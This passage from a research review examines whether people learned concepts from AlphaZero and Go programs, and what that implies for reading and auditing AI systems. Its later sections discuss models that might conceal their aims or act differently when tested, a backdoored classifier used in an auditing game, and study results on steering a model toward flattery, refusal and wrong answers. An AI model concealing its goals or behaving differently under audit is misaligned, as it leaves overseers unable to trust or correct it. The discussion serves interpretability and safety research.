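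Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, made a bolder claim in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, written with two other colleagues and released a month before the article. That paper calls the concepts "alien, but learnable" and describes the teaching as a success. The article's more cautious claim fits the data better. The results make it likely that top players can learn something useful from a short look at AlphaZero's solutions, but they don't establish that what the players learned was alien, or that it was the concept behind each set of puzzles.

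### New concepts or new combinations

The examples consist largely of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues note that human players already knew the idea of provoking a weakness, as 9.Bg5 does. The grandmaster was surprised to see it combined with a long-term queen sacrifice. Besides space and recapturing, the team's graphs link the new concepts to rook activity and king safety. These links are weak evidence, because the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a new concept would probably be linked to several human ones whatever it represented.

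A combination of themes can still be new to a player who knows each theme in it. Fifty themes can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and nobody meets all of those often enough to learn how to play each one. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that a concept related to known ideas may still be novel, because a particular arrangement of pieces brings its own considerations.

Another possibility is that AlphaZero and people share the same concepts but give them different weights. Suppose that a player compares moves by

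value = w₁ × material + w₂ × space

One move wins a pawn, which adds 1 to material, and another adds 2 to space. A player who gives material a weight of 1 and space a weight of 0.4 values the moves at 1 and 0.8, and takes the pawn. A player who instead gives space a weight of 0.6 values them at 1 and 1.2, and gains space. The two players would choose different moves even though they have the same concepts.

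Telling players to "care less about material" is too crude, because giving up material is usually a mistake and the difficulty is in knowing when it isn't. That advice would be enough, without concept vectors, if AlphaZero differed from people only in how much it values material. A rule for when space outweighs material would be much closer to a new concept, even though space and material are both familiar ideas. Examples may convey this kind of knowledge better than a general principle could.

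The paper similarly suggests that people learn strong expectations about which concepts matter in which positions and how concepts fit together, while AlphaZero has formed its own connections. As a result, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other, as when the rook crosses from h3 to a3.

They also suggest that AlphaZero and people have different aims. AlphaZero tries to play the best move, while a human player tries to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired, short of time or weak in certain positions. This could affect the puzzle scores as well as the style of play. Faced with two promising moves, a grandmaster may sensibly prefer the one that is easier to handle over the board. (AlphaZero is not entirely free of this either, since it learned from games in which the opponent was always itself.)

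Researchers could test novelty more directly by trying to build each new concept vector from the vectors for known human concepts. If a few of those nearly reproduced it, the concept would mostly be a new weighting of old ones. Researchers could also ask strong players who had not taken part in the study to describe the prototypes and find similar positions in human games. If the players easily found many such positions, the concept would be rare rather than new.

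### Ideas that people can learn and calculations that they can't

A blogger on Lichess doubts that the grandmasters learned much about concepts. The blogger argues that players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss one critical move later in the line. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. If so, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because it calculates better, and teaching them concepts would not help.

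The two worked examples partly support this. The line from 21.Qd2 to the end of AlphaZero's plan contains 12 moves by White and 11 by Black. If Black had two reasonable choices each time, there would be 2¹¹, or 2,048, lines to consider, even if White always knew the right reply. No person can examine them all. AlphaZero can examine far more lines than a person can, and the solutions shown to the players came from its search.

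But a player doesn't have to calculate the whole plan to choose 21.Qd2. The grandmaster gave three ordinary reasons for the move, and the first two don't depend on the later sacrifices. In the other puzzle, 9.Bg5 weakens Black's king without giving anything up, which is reason enough to consider it. So people can understand at least part of what makes these moves good.

Poor calculation also explains the missed puzzles better than it explains the improvement, since the players can hardly have become much better at calculating during the lesson. They may have learned which moves are worth calculating, which is useful even if it doesn't amount to a new concept. Experienced players examine only a few moves, so anything that leads them to include the right one more often should help.

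Researchers could separate the difficulty of thinking of a move from the difficulty of calculating its consequences by letting players check any line with an engine. Players who have the right idea but can't calculate it should then solve the puzzle, while those who never consider the move will still miss it. Researchers could also choose puzzles that AlphaZero's policy head solves without search, where the network only needs to recognise the type of position. If players improved only on those puzzles, it would suggest that they had learned to recognise such positions. Improvement on puzzles that need a deep search would be harder to explain this way.

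### Follow-ups

No other team seems to have repeated the teaching experiment. Lomasov and colleagues built on the study's concept analysis and noted that the analysis used only standard chess positions, but they tested a network rather than people. Running the second set of puzzles in Chess960, where players can't rely on familiar openings, could show whether the improvement carries over.

Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so another team could replicate the study without access to AlphaZero. That team could give the same positions to other strong players and add the missing control groups.

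Such a study would need many more participants. If general exposure to AlphaZero's style accounts for half of the observed gain, players who study unrelated positions would reach 36% and players who study the concepts would reach 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 310 answers from each group, or 26 players per group if each solves 12 test puzzles. There are too few world champions for this, so the study would have to include ordinary grandmasters or masters. They would probably have more to learn, but Schut and colleagues suspect that less experienced players might need a different kind of teaching.

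The article proposes making the lesson interactive. A player whose move was wrong could play it against AlphaZero and see the reply, instead of only reading why another move works. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not test, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would work out what a player already understands, give a new concept its own name, and teach the concept through conversation and puzzles chosen for that player. They expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation would be different and the player's replies would shape the lesson. Researchers could still randomly assign players to a tutor that teaches the concept or one that discusses AlphaZero's games in general, then compare their scores on the same new puzzles.

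Language models have since made part of this more realistic. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to models that can justify their moves in English, which makes it easier to learn from strong play. But as with BinProp's descriptions, these explanations may not reflect how the model actually chose the move.

Other researchers try to learn strategies in a readable form from the start. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) describes chess strategies that are built from ideas in the game's literature and meant for players to understand and use. So far these strategies imitate a human beginner better than a random baseline does, but they are far from teaching a grandmaster. The paper's goal is for strategies to measurably improve how people perform in actual games. This is a stricter goal than solving more puzzles, and Schut and colleagues did not test their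 four players in games.

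## What have players learned from the programs' moves alone?

Professional Go players make better decisions than they did before superhuman programs appeared. They studied the programs' moves and, later, their evaluations and suggested continuations, but nobody taught them concepts extracted from a network. Their improvement is clearest in the first 50 moves of a game. It is much less clear how often players understand why the new moves work.

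### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver of DeepMind says players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth, it seems to let the opponent take too much territory along the edge. Some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game paused, and the people watching spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

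Silver says the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. He adds that players now consider such a move reasonable. The 2016 version of AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, so a program that starts from human games can still depart from how humans play.

The claim that move 37 won the game is doubtful. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, evaluated the game with KataGo and found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply at move 50. AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so this was Lee's move and probably a mistake. The lack of a similar jump at move 37 isn't evidence that the move was weak. A strong program's estimate is already based on the best move being played next, so even a brilliant move may hardly change it. Judging a single move requires comparing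 it with the alternatives in the same position.

### Better decisions after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, made this comparison for more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's winning chances after both moves:

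quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give the player a 52% chance and the player's own move gives 49%, the quality is 97.

The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Games also became more original. Researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. This move tends to come later as the archive of games grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

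The team then compared novel moves with all the others, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Their results imply these average qualities, in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Over a player's 30 moves in this part of the game, a gain of 0.6 points per move would add roughly 18 points to the player's chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved.

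Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of the improvement, because novel moves improved more than ordinary ones. But novel moves used to be clearly worse than ordinary ones and have nearly caught up. Each game has only one novel move among its first 60, so the extra gain of novel moves accounts directly for less than 2% of the average improvement. Novelty could still matter indirectly, if an early novel move leads to positions that players handle better. The paper leaves open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

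### Did players memorise the moves?

Players might have improved by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. About 40% of the human decisions matched KataGo's first choice, and quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, and in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21.

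The team also checked whether players had copied their novel moves from AI programs. Novel moves came earlier even when KataGo would have played something else. The result hardly changed when the team added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive and treated them as if they had been played before 2016.

Together these tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but some of them rule out memorisation less firmly than they seem to. Suppose a player goes wrong in three positions, losing 5, 3 and 1 percentage points. She memorises the right move for the first position and learns nothing else. Her remaining mistakes now lose 2 points on average instead of 3, so her moves that differ from KataGo's have improved on average even though she understands nothing new. A player may also have copied another program's move or KataGo's second choice.

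The test on later moves has a different gap, because a whole-board position can be new even when the player has studied the pattern in each corner at home. Professionals memorise corner patterns, so a test needs to measure whether they play better in corners they could not have prepared. The replies to unexpected moves are the closest evidence, though a player who studies with a program can look up many of those too.

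### Access to a program

Players may have learned very little from the programs' moves alone at first. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.36 million decisions by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. It used Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to measure how much each decision reduced the player's winning chances compared with the program's choice.

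This loss barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee. It clearly fell only after Leela Zero became available in October 2017. Professionals who lacked access to such programs during their military service did not improve. This suggests that using the programs caused other players' improvement, although soldiers presumably also had less time for other practice.

The paper's explanation is that AlphaGo displayed only its actions, while the later tools revealed a program's reasoning. "Reasoning" seems too strong, because the tools display winning chances and the continuations the program expects. A player can learn from these that one move is better than another and what might follow, but still has to work out why the move is better.

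The tools also supplied far more moves. Cerioli and colleagues collected 70 of AlphaGo's games against professionals, whereas anyone with Leela Zero could get its move in any position, including those from their own lost games. The improvement might therefore have come from more examples, better-chosen examples or the evaluations. A trial could separate these by showing some players only the program's move and others the full analysis.

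The Korean players improved mainly in their first 50 moves, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Professionals can prepare openings at home, but middlegame positions rarely repeat. Broad principles learned from the programs would probably have helped somewhat in the middlegame too, so this pattern suggests that much of what the players learned applied only to positions close to those they had studied. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the middlegame is harder and some principles may apply only to openings.

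### Fewer patterns in the corners

Players have also become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed corner patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a corner pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board.

Before players had access to a superhuman program, the four most common patterns in a year made up 8–13% of the total. The top four's share then rose to as much as 37%. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before, soon accounted for 18.7%. The team also measured how concentrated play was by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. This sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to 20.

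The change was largest among the best players. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that top players are better able to understand moves that come without an explanation. That may be true, but these figures only measure how often players use the patterns. The best players also have the most to gain from careful preparation, so they might have memorised more. Professionals now spend less time on these opening moves and more on later ones, which is consistent with preparing the openings at home, whether or not they understand them.

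The convergence is compatible with the rise in novelty. Players can use the same corner patterns and still combine them in a way that nobody has played before. With 20 patterns to choose from in each of four corners, there are 160,000 combinations, even before counting different move orders.

The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mostly through Black's first move and White's reply. The mix of these openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Their diversity had already reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when the programs arrived. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves and found no new cluster of openings. The experiments of the early twentieth century changed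 openings far more than the programs did.

The results differ from the corner study's largely because the two studies measure different things. The first two stones usually go to one of a few points near the corners, so they are a poor guide to the eight-move sequences that follow. AlphaGo's successors seem to have changed how players continue from familiar starting points more than the starting points themselves.

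Beheim interprets the stability as a sign that people and programs had found similar openings independently, which would have left players less to learn from the programs where they agreed. Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, partly supports this. During training, the program rediscovered the corner patterns that people play, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

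### Fights across the whole board

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in style rather than in particular moves. They measured how strongly the fights on a Go board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. Their method treats each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. They use KataGo to predict who will own each part of the board, then add a stone at random and record how the prediction changes. The link between two groups is strong if the added stones tend to change the prediction for both, and it weakens with distance.

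The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it grows when many parts of the board affect one another at once. If every link has strength 1, three groups have a tension of 1 when only two of them are linked and 2 when all three are linked to each other. The team added up the average tension over the first 200 moves and compared professional games from 1980 to 2026, in four-year periods with about 150 games each.

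Tension rose over the 47 years, and a linear trend accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643). Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The paper attributes the change to players learning from AI.

The timing weakens that claim. The climb began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with Crazy Stone and other early programs that used tree search, but those programs were still much weaker than top professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Corner patterns also remained stable in those years. Other explanations for the early rise are at least as plausible. Beheim finds that openings had been changing faster since the arrival of the internet, which let players compete across borders and study large collections of games. Over the decades,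 organisers also raised the points White receives for moving second, which makes it harder for Black to win by playing defensively.

AI could still have accelerated a trend that began for other reasons, but the published data can hardly test this. The data divide 2008 to 2015 into only two four-year periods, too few to establish where the trend was heading. The peak period also begins in January 2016, almost two years before Leela Zero's release, so it mixes games from before and after most players could study with a superhuman program. Yearly figures would be more informative, especially if they separated players with early access to these programs from those without.

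Some of the other results do suggest that AI influenced professionals. Among human players of different ranks, tension falls as skill rises, so if professionals had simply become better in the old style, one would expect the tension in their games to have fallen over time rather than risen. Their games have also moved close to Leela Zero's level of tension. But professionals may have changed their style for reasons unrelated to AI, and the measure can't distinguish players who deliberately keep several fights open from those who reach such positions by following prepared moves.

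### AlphaZero's ideas in chess

Chess players had used engines stronger than themselves for years before AlphaZero, so they had less to gain from another one, but its style attracted them. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan described AlphaZero's recurring habits, such as advancing the rook's pawn towards the enemy king and giving up material for active pieces. Their work shows that strong players can put some of a program's habits into words from its moves alone, but not that the network represents those habits in the same way or that readers of the book play better.

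There is little evidence that grandmasters took up these ideas. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) says that top players advance the h-pawn more often, but calls this anecdotal. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* describes an approach against the Grünfeld, a popular defence for Black, that spread quickly from 2019 as top players adopted neural-network engines. It also attributes major advances in all the popular openings to disagreements between classical and neural-network engines, as players revise old lines. This suggests that players take up moves the engines recommend, but doesn't show whether they understand the reasons.

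Studies of the overall quality of play disagree. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) reports that elite players' decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, and that neural-network engines had not yet had a significant effect on the best of them. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a conference abstract by Bilalic and Vaci that uses 2.8 million decisions, instead links these engines with a substantial improvement. Both find a gain in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet spread, though the 2024 article finds a marked one only among the youngest top players. Any further gain from neural networks therefore seems small enough that finding it depends on the method of analysis.

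One would expect this contrast with Go if players learn most when a superhuman program first becomes available. Chess players had already learned a great deal from earlier engines, so AlphaZero's arrival is a poor test of how much people can learn from a program's moves.

### Copying a move and knowing why it works

Frequent agreement with a program is weak evidence that a player is imitating it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now replicate the programs' moves, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. But about 40% of the decisions in Shin and colleagues' study matched KataGo's, and most of those came from games before AlphaGo. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a strong player will often agree with a strong program because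 both have found the best move.

The sudden spread of corner patterns that hardly anyone had played before is better evidence of copying. Players' better replies to unexpected moves are the best sign of more than copying, since a player who knew only a fixed sequence would have no answer ready. But a good reply could come from a well-trained feel for the position rather than a reason the player could state.

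One player quoted in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" more than thinking through each move. In the same article, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI's moves. This would mean that players can learn many of the programs' ideas without being able to describe them, as Schut and colleagues suspected might be true of some of AlphaZero's concepts.

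Researchers could test directly whether players understand a new move by asking them when it stops working. They could take a corner pattern that became popular after 2017 and alter the surrounding stones so that it is a good choice in some positions and a mistake in others. Players who had only copied the pattern would use it even where it is a mistake, unlike those who understood it or had developed a sound feeling for it. Asking players to explain their choices could help to distinguish understanding from feeling.

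Go professionals improved by using programs whose networks they could not read, so a grandmaster's better score after studying AlphaZero's solutions does not by itself show that concept vectors helped. Researchers would have to compare that lesson with equal time spent using an ordinary engine on positions chosen by the player or a coach.

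## What do the game results imply for reading other superhuman AI systems?

The game results are good evidence that people will be able to read some of the concepts in other superhuman systems, but poor evidence that they could read all the important ones or would know which ones they had missed. How much this matters depends on why someone wants to read the system. A doctor can learn from a single readable concept in a diagnostic program, but a developer deciding whether a program is safe also needs to know about the concepts that nobody found.

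### The argument from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero partly as a hard test. Unlike the networks that researchers had read before, it had no human data to learn from and it outperformed people. The team reasoned that if human concepts appeared even there, they would probably appear elsewhere too. With the grandmaster study added, the argument runs as follows:

1. AlphaZero formed many human concepts without any human games to learn from.
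2. It formed them because they help in playing chess.
3. People could learn some of its concepts that they did not have before.
4. Other superhuman systems resemble AlphaZero in these respects.
5. People should therefore be able to read at least part of what those systems represent.

The evidence that AlphaZero's network represents human concepts is strong, even though the probes recovered many of them only in part. But AlphaZero is superhuman only with its search, a procedure that people wrote and can follow step by step. A language model that answers immediately has no such procedure outside its network. If its answers are superhuman, the network itself must be superhuman, and the AlphaZero studies did not examine such a network.

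AlphaZero probably shares concepts with people because those concepts are useful, since the values of its pieces changed when DeepMind changed the rules. But which concepts are useful also depends on the learner. Human concepts partly make up for how little people can calculate and remember, so a system that can do far more of both may need fewer of them. Chess programs, for example, can play any endgame with up to seven pieces perfectly without any concepts, by looking it up in a database of results. The Hex agent never fully learned to avoid dead cells, which matter to human players but rarely affected its results.

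The claim that people learned new concepts from AlphaZero is the weakest, because the four grandmasters may only have picked up its general style. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the team taught the grandmasters only concepts that a weaker network had already learned. Some of the vectors the team excluded this way were probably noise, and others may have represented real concepts that were too hard for the weaker network.

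Even if the grandmasters learned nothing specific, a network trained without human games still formed concepts that people recognise, and other systems that face the same problems as people will probably form some too. This argument does not support the stronger conclusion that people will be able to understand most of what matters in such a system.

### What makes chess an easy case

AlphaZero receives the complete position, and the rules never change, so a formula can label 100,000 positions for a probe. Researchers have to rely on someone's judgement to label that many conversations as honest or manipulative, because no formula can do it. Results from Go suggest that probes work less well with such labels, since the probes that Tomlin and colleagues fitted did much worse on reviewers' comments than on patterns with exact rules.

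Chess players also have names for many of the ideas a chess network might represent. But a program that predicts the behaviour of proteins or materials may rely on quantities that no scientist has defined, in which case researchers have no defined concept to probe for.

Ideas about chess are also easier to check than ideas in medicine. Suppose a program for diagnosing cancer represents an unfamiliar pattern in scans. The pattern could be an early sign of disease or come from a type of scanner that hospitals use for their sickest patients. Reading the network can't settle which, and a clinical trial might take years. Even in Go, where a game takes minutes, players trusted KataGo's evaluations of ring-shaped groups for years before anyone discovered the errors.

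The grandmasters were also exceptional students. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. World champions were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts with help. A system much further ahead of humans might use concepts that depend on other unfamiliar concepts, so even the best experts would need a long course of study rather than a few examples.

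The most important difference for safety is that AlphaZero has one known goal, winning the game. Researchers knew this goal before they looked inside, so their work could not test whether people would detect an unknown one. AlphaZero's training also did not reward concealment, because no part of it depended on what a probe would find. Training a language model on people's approval of its answers, by contrast, might reward it for appearing to have different aims from the ones it has.

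### Learning from a system and trusting it

In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at the AI company OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, and he hoped such work would help people learn and make AI safer. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes his ideas, and Olah called the account accurate. One is "microscope AI", in which people would train a network to make predictions, look inside to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, instead of building a system that acts in the world. Another is auditing, in which developers inspect a system before they release it and retrain it if they find a problem.

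Auditing sets a much higher standard than learning. Suppose that a network contains 50 ideas that would be new and useful to people, and that a method finds each one with a probability of only 10%. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

Now suppose that a network has ten features that could each cause serious harm, and that a better method finds each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that it finds all ten is

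0.9¹⁰ = 35%

To raise this to 95%, the method would have to find each feature with a probability of about 99.5%. These figures assume that the method's misses are independent. But it might miss a whole class of features for the same reason, such as having no labels for them, in which case running it again would not help.

Misinterpreting a system also does more damage in auditing than in chess. A chess player who misunderstands one of AlphaZero's ideas can try it out and will probably lose a few games, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a system has no harmful features may release it.

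Olah's team therefore wanted methods that would find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". They measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then looks inside the network to work out what was changed, without seeing its errors. The attack on KataGo shows that finding problems reliably is hard in practice, because researchers found the altered activations only after the attacker had shown them where to look.

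Games have so far provided little support even for the microscope. Daniel Filan noted in a later comment on evhub's post that Go players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and evaluations but, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the networks' internals. He added that nobody seemed to know whether the programs understood the mathematical theory of the late endgame, though this would be unusually easy to check. In chess, the study by Schut and colleagues comes closest to success.

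The game results give the most support to reading a system in order to learn from it, but this is also the use for which people have the best alternative. They can often just watch a program play and check its evaluations, as Go professionals did. An auditor can't rely on watching if the system might behave differently in a test.

### Olah's conjecture about unfamiliar concepts

Olah also conjectured that how easily people can understand a network changes as it gets more capable. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Larger ones are harder, he suggested, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. He thought that networks approaching human performance can represent these concepts properly, so people recognise them. Beyond that level, the concepts remain clear-cut but become increasingly "alien".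 His evidence was that more powerful image classifiers tended to have more understandable concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet.

A reader asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero would fall on this curve. He called his answer "wild speculation" because he could not examine the program. He thought it must have concepts that Go players lacked, but hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected readability to decline gradually as the concepts, though extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, took more and more work to master.

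The grandmasters' comments on AlphaZero's ideas fit that description, but one program isn't enough to determine the shape of a curve. A test would need to compare networks of increasing strength beyond the human level. The reported drift away from human concepts in late layers is only a comparison between parts of a single network. Probes for human concepts would also be unsuitable for the test, because their scores would fall whether the new concepts were clear but unfamiliar or just confused.

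*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Olah's former collaborator Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, casts doubt on the early part of the curve. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none they could interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but the concepts were not confused. If he is right, the improvement from AlexNet to InceptionV1 may have had little to do with approaching human performance, and there is less reason to expect a peak at that level.

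Cammarata also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from China. In a preliminary count, roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, which is some evidence that models do not become sharply harder to read as they grow. He presents all this as a working hypothesis. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

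Naming what each neuron responds to is also only part of understanding a network. When researchers traced the mate in one that Leela's network missed, they could name the features involved but could not explain most of the mistake. In a related objection to Olah's conjecture, Filan argues that a concept can be easy for its owner to use but hard to recover from outside. For example, people use their own concepts effortlessly, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

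Hubinger himself doubts the last part of the curve. He thinks readability falls there only because people are reading unaided, and that it might keep rising if AI systems helped them. This seems plausible for learning, where people can test what the assistant tells them. For auditing, it moves part of the problem to the assistant, because people would have to trust its reading of concepts they can't follow themselves.

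### New words for people and machines

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, doubts that existing words are enough to understand AI, even now. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, she and two colleagues propose that people and machines develop new words for each other's concepts. A good word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. For example, saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is true but too vague to predict its moves, while a complete list of its calculations would be too detailed to use.

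They also hope that new words will stop researchers from seeing only what they expect. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. An invented name would have reminded people that the neuron might track something slightly different. The term "king safety" could mislead researchers in the same way, since Stockfish's network appears to evaluate king safety differently from the handcrafted function.

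To show how this could work, they added words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers adjusted only the new word's embedding, e, to solve

minimise over e: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a request that contains the new word, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is one that does not. The loss L is small when the model clearly favours y⁺. All other parameters stay fixed, so the model works exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

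Without a new word, Gemma never wrote answers of several hundred words on the test questions, even when asked to. One new word made it much better at this. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word raised that chance substantially.

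Both words convey a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to people, the researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma itself had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and Gemma could refuse even a request for a tiramisu recipe. This shows that Gemma's standards include giving low scores to refusals, but the researchers could have learned that by sorting its answers by score.

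*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also tested whether Gemma could explain its new words. The team asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and then used the description in place of the word. In the table, 100% means that the answers changed as much as the training examples differed from Gemma's usual answers.

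| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | Effect of the new word | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% |
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% |
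| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% |

The descriptions worked well, which is surprising because Gemma had never seen a definition of any of the words. But some of the success may have come from the stronger model, which could have detected the behaviour in Gemma's replies themselves, for instance if they were very short. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

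A description can also have the right effect without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, or to refuse to engage. Following it does produce wrong answers, but a person who read it would not learn that the word simply meant "incorrect".

The team also found what they call a machine-only synonym. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a larger Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The two models evidently share an association that people would not guess, although this may be only because Google trained both.

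Most of these concepts are human ones. The closest to a machine-only concept was that of answers more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. Nobody has defined such answers in ordinary words. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when given the new word for them, compared with 28% when it saw only five examples. But when given a word for short answers, trained at the same time, it produced the more probable answers 72% of the time, and 63% of its answers to the first word were short. The concept Gemma learned may therefore have been largely brevity.

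No one in either study tried to learn a machine's concept from a new word. The grandmaster study is still the closest test of this, but it used positions without words.

### Do all capable learners share the same concepts?

New words would matter less if machine and human concepts became more alike as machines improved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations in different AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. For example, a vision model might place a photo of a dog closer to a photo of a wolf than to one of a teapot. A language model trained without any images might arrange the captions of those photos in the same way.

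The best argument for this view is that the world limits the ways a system can predict it well. Wolves resemble dogs more than they resemble teapots, and a model that ignored this would make worse predictions. Chess gives some support, since AlphaZero arrived at roughly the textbook values of the pieces, and probes gave similar results for a second AlphaZero run and for Leela.

Kim and her colleagues reply that this trend will not continue. They argue that the gap between people and machines could narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but will probably widen again once machines can do things no person can. They also note that changing a single meaningless word can completely alter a model's response, and that nobody has explained this in human terms.

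Researchers also disagree about the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a proof that larger models have more opportunities for their activations to correlate with any given property by chance. Some of the apparent convergence might therefore come from size alone. Comparisons with untrained networks of the same size, like the baselines McGrath and colleagues used, could help measure how much.

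A more serious problem appeared in Go, where several programs, including a transformer with a quite different design, shared the weakness in handling ring-shaped groups. Networks can therefore agree because they make the same mistake, and a concept that many machines share isn't necessarily true or familiar to people. Networks can also share most of their concepts and still act differently, as separately trained versions of AlphaZero did with the Berlin defence.

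The convergence hypothesis is most convincing for concepts that any good predictor of the same data would need. A rare but dangerous feature, such as a response to one unusual kind of request, may barely improve prediction, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect such a feature to be shared or recognisable.

### Turning activations into text

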